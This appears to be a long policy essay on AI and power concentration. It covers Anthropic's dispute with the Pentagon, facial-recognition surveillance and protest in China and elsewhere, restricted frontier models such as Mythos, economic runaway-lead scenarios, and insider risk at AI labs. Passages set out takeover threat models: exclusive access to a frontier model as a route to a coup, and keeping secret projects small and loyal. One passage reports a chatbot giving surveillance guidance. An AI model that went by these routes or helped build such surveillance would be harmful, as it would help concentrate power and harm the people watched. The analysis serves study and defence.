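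### How well refusal works

Anthropic's refusal did not keep capable AI out of the Pentagon for long. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's action, Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, Michael said, and was installing models from OpenAI and Google on classified networks with little disruption, according to MeriTalk.

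Anthropic's rivals seem to have resisted less. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, but the January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in all new AI contracts, so a supplier that wanted to keep a firm exclusion would have needed an exception from Hegseth.

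Refusal by suppliers is weaker than refusal by soldiers because a government that wants a model needs only one supplier to agree, while a coup may need ten commanders to comply, so a single refusal can be enough to stop it. Suppose four companies have good enough models, and each independently refuses with probability 0.5. The chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If punishing one company lowers the other three's probability of refusing to 0.3, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 1.4%.

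A shared standard could lead the companies to refuse together. Anthropic has some support inside rival companies, as employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on its side in the D.C. Circuit. One company's refusal would also matter more if its model were far ahead. In April, while the government was defending the blacklist in court, White House officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. Having a model that the government cannot easily replace seems to protect a company somewhat, but there is no sign that Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity persuaded the Pentagon to accept the exclusions.

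Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the $200 million agreement. Over a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about dealing with it. Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the next company to refuse can count less on the courts. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

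Even if the Pentagon had signed the exclusions, Anthropic could not have checked that it was honouring them, because Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. The exclusions were, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". The government version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. An independent inspector who could see those scores could make a promise like this much easier to enforce.

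Training the model to refuse would avoid the problem of detection, since the model would refuse whether or not anyone was watching. But the D.C. Circuit's majority counted trained restrictions against Claude. Law-following AI might have a better chance, because a model that refuses only illegal orders is compatible, in principle, with a contract for any lawful use. The Pentagon would still worry that the model might refuse a lawful order by mistake.

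The refusal at least made the disagreement public. The Pentagon's memorandum might have attracted little attention if every supplier had signed. By April, the Congressional Research Service had briefed legislators on the dispute in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Refusal may work better as a warning to legislators than as a lasting obstacle, because it gives them a few months to act before the government finishes changing suppliers.

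### Contracts, company policies and statutes

A contract term lasts only while both sides want it. The Pentagon can refuse to renew, as it did here, and a supplier can agree to drop the term in negotiations, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests a government might also be able to keep the model and discard the terms. He did not carry out the threat, so nobody knows whether the courts would have allowed it.

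A company's own policy is even easier to change, since its leaders don't need the customer's agreement. They may weaken it to win a contract, or a new chief executive may disagree with it. How firmly a company keeps to its policy therefore depends partly on who can overrule its leaders, and Anthropic's unusual ownership affects who can do so there. Anthropic's policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection that its commercial policy did not.

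The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court by joining a brief led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026). But EFF also argues that people's privacy should not depend on companies' choices. The events of 2026 support this argument, because Americans' protection from one kind of surveillance changed without a vote in Congress when the Pentagon switched suppliers.

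A statute would apply to every supplier and to any model the government built. To repeal it, a president would need a majority in both houses of Congress. But a statute is hard to pass, because a president who opposes it can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but it lapsed without passing the Senate.

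Officials can also ignore a statute until somebody stops them. Hegseth had no legal authority for his order to contractors, yet it stood for 27 days before Lin blocked it, and in that time many contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had announced the order on social media. People whose movements an agency had secretly analysed would not know they had grounds to sue, so a law against buying bulk data would also need to require audits and reports to Congress.

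## Facial recognition and protest in China: surveillance as a means of rule

Between 2013 and 2019, police forces and other public security agencies in China signed 28,023 contracts with companies that make facial-recognition software. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used these contracts to test whether the software reduces unrest, and found that it does, but only partly. A ruler who could stop opposition from forming would not have to depend on soldiers being willing to act against a crowd, as Yoon did in Seoul.

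### From a camera to an arrest

To prevent protests, a government has to collect data about people, link it to names, predict who might organise one, and deter or detain them. Police in China's western region of Xinjiang do this with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), mainly against the Uyghur minority. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) report in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that the platform draws on biometric, medical, utility, location and communications records, and on databases of second-hand cars.

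Facial recognition helps most with linking a stranger in a video to a name and an address. The software turns the face into a string of numbers and searches for the closest match among stored photographs. In 2018, one city's police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

IJOP's cameras are advanced, but its predictions can be crude. Simple if-then rules determine whom the police detain, and the supposed signs of criminality include emotions and changes in facial expression. Officials can also enter religious activities, such as donating to a mosque, into the system.

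Moscow offers clearer examples of detention. The city introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system in its metro, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested past protesters shortly before major holidays, when no new protest had taken place.

Protesters face much the same coordination problem as coup plotters, since most will come only if they expect a crowd. Cameras make it riskier to be among the first to arrive, so a few arrests can deter many people. Not knowing who is watching adds to the fear. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026) describes North Korean defectors who, while living in China, could not tell risky uses of a phone from routine ones and treated everything they did online as a potential threat.

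Defectors have far more to fear than most residents because China can send them back. But a milder version of the same effect appeared in the United States in June 2013. Visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately after news of the National Security Agency's online surveillance, according to *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025).

### What the police bought and what happened to unrest

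Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 instances of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news articles. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott something. The researchers matched the events with police contracts by prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) and calendar quarter.

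Police buy more software where there has been unrest, so a simple comparison could make the software look useless, or even like a cause of unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The increase was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38, when the researchers used only the unrest they could attribute to the weather.

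Weather is useful here because the police don't control it. On a day when people elsewhere are protesting, two cities with the same grievances may have different weather, and a thunderstorm can affect whether anyone turns out. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Weather predicted little by itself, but it helped predict unrest when people in other places were already protesting.

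For their main test, the researchers compared how strongly the weather affected unrest in prefectures with more or less police software. Leaving out the control variables and a direct effect of the software that was close to zero, their estimate was

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × S,

where W is how far the weather favoured unrest and S is how much facial-recognition software the police had already bought. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average. If a prefecture has an average amount of software (S = 0), a one-unit increase in W raises unrest by 0.92. If S = 1, it raises unrest by only 0.69, which is a quarter less. A similar increase in software and high-resolution cameras together reduced the weather's effect by more than half, while cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

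The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, since the study's standard errors are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to about half. The software also wasn't assigned to cities at random. A city that buys a lot of it may also recruit more informants, who could be the real cause of the reduction in unrest. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these alternative explanations. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent, modern local government. Past unrest didn't explain the result either, and controlling for police hiring left it almost unchanged.

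China censors its press, so news reports are also an imperfect record of unrest there. Censorship is unlikely to explain all of the effect, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. But the study cannot show whether people gave up their grievances or only stopped expressing them in public. Beraja and colleagues do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Their data end before the large protests of 2022 and before language models came into wide use. Later research has mostly described how surveillance systems operate, without repeating the measurement.

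The contracts also made the companies more productive. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Companies that won contracts from other public bodies in prefectures with similar unrest gained less, which suggests that police contracts had another benefit, perhaps access to police data. The companies with police contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, although very few exported anything.

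Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because police purchases fund better software, which makes the police more effective. If so, a dictatorship need not fall behind, at least in the technologies that help it rule. But the evidence for this is a count of new products and major upgrades, most of which are small improvements.

### Fewer people needed to watch

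A year after buying facial-recognition AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. So even the software of the 2010s seems to have reduced the state's need for officers' cooperation, at least on the street. People still had a lot to read, such as social media posts, informants' reports and case files.

Language models can do much of that reading. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses them to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. They can also help hide protests from people who were not there. When ASPI's researchers gave an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest about human rights in Xinjiang, it generated a description of people "holding signs with incorrect statements", according to Global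 Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

AI models can also reduce the work of building surveillance tools. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it had traced to China after their users asked ChatGPT to debug a program for finding human-rights demonstrations on social media. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, recounts that they also used it to translate announcements of Uyghur rights protests and to write sales material promising to pass the results to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. Nobody outside the operation knows how well the program worked, but this work would once have required programmers, translators and a marketing department.

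Such help was still available after OpenAI's ban. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, and it gave substantive guidance for 33 of them. The requests were not a representative sample. A developer can't simply make its model refuse them all, because some could have come from someone with an innocent purpose.

AI may let a few analysts watch a whole city, but police officers still have to make the arrests, and they can be slow or look the other way, as the soldiers in Seoul did.

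### Protests that surveillance did not prevent

In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict pandemic controls, people in several Chinese cities gathered to protest, many holding blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules yet. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a surveillance system designed to pick out individuals struggled against a crowd with a shared grievance. The economic cost of the controls was also pushing the government to relax them, so the protests may not have been the only cause. The police later detained some protesters, and the protesters gained no say in how the country is governed.

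Iran installed AI-equipped street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Despite its surveillance, the government still depended on forces willing to shoot, and it survived by having them fire on the protesters. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

These events are consistent with the findings of Beraja and colleagues, who measured how police software affects ordinary local unrest. Surveillance may suppress many small protests and still fail against a rare national one. It might even make a national protest more likely, because the central government learns from small protests where local officials are failing. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that if frightened people pretend to be content, rulers can mistake their silence for support. They draw on the economist Timur Kuran's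 idea of preference falsification, which means hiding one's real views under social or political pressure. AI trained on what such people do and write will learn from their pretence.

Officials can also distort the system. In 2022, depositors who had lost access to their money in rural banks in Henan province planned to travel and protest. Local officials reportedly switched the depositors' pandemic health codes to red, which stopped them from travelling. The switch suppressed a protest in the short term, but it also showed people that the codes could be used for political purposes. Local officials also have a reason to hide unrest from the central government when it judges them by how calm their districts are.

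Errors are a further problem when the police search a whole population for a few dissidents. In an example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those it flags is a threat. Scanning 1.4 billion people would produce about 14 million false alarms.

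I think Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of computing power can solve this. If a second check were also 99% accurate and made its errors independently, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, and a language model might do the checking cheaply. The errors often wouldn't be independent, because both checks would rely on the same records of people who are trying to look harmless. But false alarms are also only an obstacle if the government minds punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, arbitrary criteria led to mass detention, and the system continued to expand.

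The calculation also matters much less after a protest has started. If police film 1,000 demonstrators, they want to identify everyone in the footage, and the software only has to match faces to photographs. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of known people. That may be enough for a government that only wants people to fear being recognised.

### Whether democracies share the risky features

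Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, including IJOP and Sfera, across ten stages, from conception to current use. Three of the others come from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Under every kind of government, they found features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as merged databases, gaps in the law and safeguards that users can ignore.

Flock Safety, a private American company, has licence-plate cameras in over 6,000 cities. Police must record why they search its data, but they often enter reasons too vague for anyone to audit. In Britain, where 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, officers have wide discretion because the country has no specific law on the technology. Human review can be just as weak a safeguard. Israel's military said that analysts verified the targets suggested by Lavender, a system used in Gaza, but investigative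 reporters found that some analysts had spent only 20 seconds on each target.

The comparison shows that democracies have some of the parts a government could use to build a system like IJOP, but not that they are equally close to using them that way. Sania and colleagues chose only six systems, all of types already associated with authoritarian uses, and left the features that might protect people for later research.

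Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than Dutch citizens. City officials cancelled it after audits, and it is the only one of the six systems that a government has formally dismantled. Flock's network would be harder to dismantle because thousands of police departments, businesses and neighbourhood associations would each have to decide to leave.

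### Barriers before and after the system exists

**Keeping databases separate** works best if it starts before anyone has linked them. If the transport authority never learns passengers' names, the police can't get the names from it. Once the records are linked, officials can copy them, and a later government inherits them. Sania and colleagues recommend strict limits on sharing data between agencies and on how long agencies keep it. Deletion is the stronger protection, since AI can often match separate sets of records without names. If cameras had to erase footage after a week, a new ruler would have only one week of footage to search. Legislatures would have to pass such rules while the police still had an honest reason to accept them, because a ruler who already has the linked database has little reason to give it up.

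Tests before launch can also stop a system, as they did in Amsterdam. Sania and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results would lead to cancellation, making it easier for officials to withdraw without embarrassment. But such tests only stop systems that perform badly, so a system that identified protesters perfectly would pass.

**Export controls** can delay a government that has to buy surveillance technology abroad. They can do little to keep facial recognition from China, since Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government accuracy ranking cited by Beraja and colleagues. China is also the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to a summary of ASPI's report quoted in Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025), so a country refused by a Western supplier can often buy from China instead. Controls on advanced chips might do more to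 limit surveillance by large language models, although some capable Chinese models are free to download. A supplier can still withhold updates after delivery, which matters if protesters keep changing their methods.

Warrants can work after a surveillance system exists, provided that judges are independent, the police obey them, and the warrant requirement covers the data in question. American agencies have avoided needing warrants by buying data. In Russia, a 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement from its restrictions. Moscow's metro cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin after he held a one-man demonstration in 2019. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognising the court.

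The European Union's AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions that Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow: searches for victims of crimes such as kidnapping, imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and searches for suspects in serious crimes. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and the police must first assess the effect on people's rights and register the system. In an emergency, the police can start before completing some of these steps.

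The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But it covers only live identification. The law treats identification from recordings separately, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains, so police could film a demonstration and identify the participants the next day. A one-day delay makes little difference to someone deciding whether to attend. The Act classes systems that identify people from recordings as high-risk and will require approval to search for suspects with them, but a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027. The Act does not cover systems used solely for national security.

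The Act also bans building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. That rule restricts what can be built, whereas the ban on live facial recognition restricts only how it is used, so police forces can own the equipment for exceptions such as finding a kidnapped child. The same cameras and software can also find a protester, and a government that stopped obeying the courts would already have them installed.

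## Restricted frontier models: whether one company or country could pull far ahead

Any police force with enough money can buy facial-recognition software, but the most capable AI models are sometimes harder to get. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. Someone with exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's might use it to win a war, dominate an economy or carry out a coup. How likely that is depends on how far one developer's best AI is ahead of its rivals' (the capability lead) and how long that lead lasts.

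### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

Anthropic restricted the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

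Project Glasswing, the programme for selected users, was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, JPMorganChase and Nvidia, as well as Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

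OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to catch up with Mythos Preview after only 23 days. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the model completed in 3 out of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 out of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

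But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the version Glasswing partners received completed the attack in 6 out of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5, and also completed a harder simulation that no model had finished before. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, which puts Mythos Preview roughly four months ahead of its nearest rival.

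An earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, put the model less than a month ahead of the trend and level with GPT-5.5, but it relied partly on results for the early version. The lead was also less clear in finding flaws than in exploiting them. When the maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though the program had already been heavily audited and scanned with other AI tools.

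By November OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a test of complete attacks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had scored 29% in the spring. The two companies' scores are based on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rival overtook Mythos Preview within about seven months. By then Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5.2, which scored 76%.

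### Other restricted models

Developers had held models back before. OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so for seven months its staff had a much better model than the public did.

Anthropic now restricts particular skills more than whole models. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Vetted organisations can apply for the version without those limits. The public therefore gets most of the benefit of each new model, but Anthropic still decides who may use the skills most relevant to carrying out an attack or defending against one.

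The US government can also decide who gets to use a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported, the government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, starting with a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

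The controls were brief, but they showed that a government can cut the rest of the world off from a leading model almost immediately. A government that wanted exclusive access could therefore restrict an existing model instead of building its own.

### How a short lead could become a large one

A lead of a few months matters little if everyone is moving at the same modest speed, but it could matter far more if AI took over AI research. The leading company could then run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers. Those copies would develop a better model, whose copies would develop the next one faster.

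The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the leader would gain about 35 points in the three months before its rival could automate research too. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, according to Epoch AI.

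If the rival then progressed just as fast, the gap would stay at 35 points. It would widen further only if research kept accelerating, which depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, but the next generation takes 1.5 times as much work because the easy discoveries have already been made. If the first generation takes six months, the second takes 6 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. Mathematically, infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months, so some other limit would have to stop the process. But if each generation takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third 13.5, so progress slows.

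Slow experiments are one such limit. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments. AI that made the thinking and coding ten times as fast would cut a year's work to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 years, so research would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, research could go ten times as fast only if experiments had originally taken up a tenth of the time or less.

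The leader could run more experiments at once with more chips, but it cannot copy chips the way it copies software. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and rivals are buying it too. AI researchers might get around the shortage by designing smaller experiments or more efficient training methods. Limited compute therefore makes a tenfold acceleration less likely but does not rule it out.

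The evidence so far is mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, the new model was five to seven months ahead of their trend, which looked like a sign of acceleration. When *How good is Mythos?* included other companies' models, Mythos Preview's lead in general ability shrank to one or two months. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, above the recent trend, but Bogaart and colleagues note that this is a single data point. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work.

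### Whether a leader could outgrow the world

A country with much better AI might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, simply by growing faster. Suppose that it starts with 10% of world output and grows 30% a year, while everyone else grows 3%. Its output is at first one-ninth of everyone else's, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03 each year. To produce 99% of world output, it needs a ratio of 99, which is 891 times higher. The number of years this takes is

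ln 891 ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 29.

If the country doubled its output every year, it would need about 10 years. No large economy has come close to sustaining either rate, so the argument depends on AI and robots doing physical work as well as office work.

Imitation changes the result a great deal. If copying the leader's technology raised everyone else's growth to 20%, the leader would need about 85 years. If the others matched its 30% growth after five years, its share would stop rising at about 26%.

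Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility, in which larger economies grow faster. Today an economy cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. Once it can build more AI and robots, more output means more labour, which produces still more output. A simple equation for this is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose that the leader starts with 60% of world output, the others have 40%, and k is 1/6000. After 90 units of time the leader's output has risen from 60 to 600, while the others' has risen from 40 to 100, so the leader's share is now 86%. After 99 units its share is 98%. Real growth would hit physical limits, but the larger economy could pull far ahead before that happened.

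This argument reverses if the other countries trade freely with one another. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so together they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. But cutting off trade would seriously harm a leader, because no country can make advanced chips alone.

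Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers abroad, so American companies would compete to sell it there. An AI might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, for example, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that enriched its own companies. Forethought suggests that a small group might do so if it had already taken over the government in a coup. Outgrowing the world would then extend a domestic power grab, so barriers against coups would help prevent it.

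Rivals would also see the leader pulling ahead. In the 30% example, the leader takes more than nine years to pass half of world output, which gives other countries time to form a trading bloc, withhold materials or threaten war. If the leader doubled its output every year, they would have only about three years. Forethought sets military responses aside but considers whether members of a winning bloc would hold back for fear of being left behind next: if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the rest. A shared ideology might overcome that fear.

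A single company would find it much harder. Forethought imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. At one doubling a year, which Forethought considers more realistic soon after AI matches human abilities, reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years. The company's monopoly would probably not last that long, and its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

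If a country did get far ahead, it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the first country able to collect the rest could keep its advantage even after others had copied its technology.

### The gaps in late 2026

The leading American companies are close together. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record on Epoch's index, 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. By 17 November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Different companies also lead in different fields. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

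Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are longer. CAISI, a US government testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the shorter estimates probably understate the lag.

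It is also unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. SemiAnalysis, a research company, finds that each open-weight generation takes half as long as the last to match the first closed model of its era. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the average delay rose from about three months in autumn 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States, perhaps three to eight months. The gap in compute is much wider. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Smuggling narrows the gap a little, and trade data suggest that about $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia (summarised in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If AI automated research, the compute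 gap could matter more than the gap between models, because a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many AI researchers and far more experiments.

Compute is also concentrated among companies, as Stead and Hobbs's figures for Nvidia and the three big cloud providers show. That concentration can restrain a model developer that has to rent its chips, since Amazon, Google or Microsoft could refuse to supply it. It would not restrain Google, which develops frontier models and has its own data centres and chips. Broadcom, which produces those chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026, so Google is becoming less dependent on Nvidia.

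### Barriers to a runaway lead

A legislature with the same AI as the executive could check the government's claims, and auditors could look for weaknesses before a plotter exploited them. Congress would have to make such access a legal right, since a company can end a contract and the June order cut off everyone at once. Allied governments are in a weaker position. AISI could test Mythos Preview before its release only because Anthropic allowed it. Copies of leading models running in several allied countries' own data centres would be much harder to withdraw, though each copy would give thieves another target. Allies do have some bargaining power, because making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML.

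Open weights would be the hardest barrier for a leader to undo. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. AISI treats this as a danger because criminals can use the model too, but it also prevents any president or chief executive from taking the model away from the public. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting access to cyber skills is no longer possible. That may be true while progress is steady, but if research became ten times as fast, an open-weight model three months behind would be 35 points behind. People would also still need chips to run it. Open weights also require companies to keep publishing their models and governments to allow it. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according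 to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Spreading compute more widely would help with the shortage of chips. Governments could build public data centres, and competition authorities could stop one company from buying up most of the supply. This takes years, but if capacity keeps doubling every nine months, three-quarters of the compute in use 18 months from now will be new, so its distribution can still change. A leader would also struggle to reverse the change, because it cannot close a data centre in another country by changing the law. US export controls work in the opposite direction, since they aim to keep China behind. They reduce the chance that China's government will pull ahead and increase the chance that an American company or government will.

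These measures will come too late if nobody outside knows about the lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached today's public scores earlier with private models. A law could require developers to report when an internal model passes certain thresholds, such as doubling the speed of their own research. Measuring this would be difficult. For example, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main set of cyber tests on every attempt, so its limit could not be measured with those tests. Employees who use the models every day would notice a sudden acceleration, and legal protection for whistleblowers would make it harder for a company to hide one. A government that wanted the lead for itself could classify the reports, so developers should have to send them to the legislature as well.

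## Ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic: who can overrule a laboratory's leaders

OpenAI and Anthropic each answer to a separate body whose job is to put the public ahead of profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, can replace all of OpenAI's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of Anthropic's. Each company's directors can legally dismiss its chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned four days later.

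### The danger from insiders

A developer's leaders can use its best model before anyone outside knows it exists. OpenAI's staff had a seven-month head start with GPT-4, and a similar one could matter far more once AI speeds up AI research. The leaders also decide which employees get access and what to tell the directors about the model. Forethought's report on coups treats exclusive access to the most powerful AI as a route to power, and a chief executive would be among the first people able to take that route.

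For now, a chief executive who wanted to misuse a model would need a lot of help. Researchers would have to adapt it, engineers would have to run it, and the security team would have to ignore what it saw. Automation would reduce the number of people needed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

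When fewer people are involved, there are also fewer who might talk. If each person who knows about a secret project has a 5% chance of exposing it (an invented figure), independently of the others, a project with 100 staff has only a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while one with five staff has a 77% chance. A leader would also choose those five for their loyalty.

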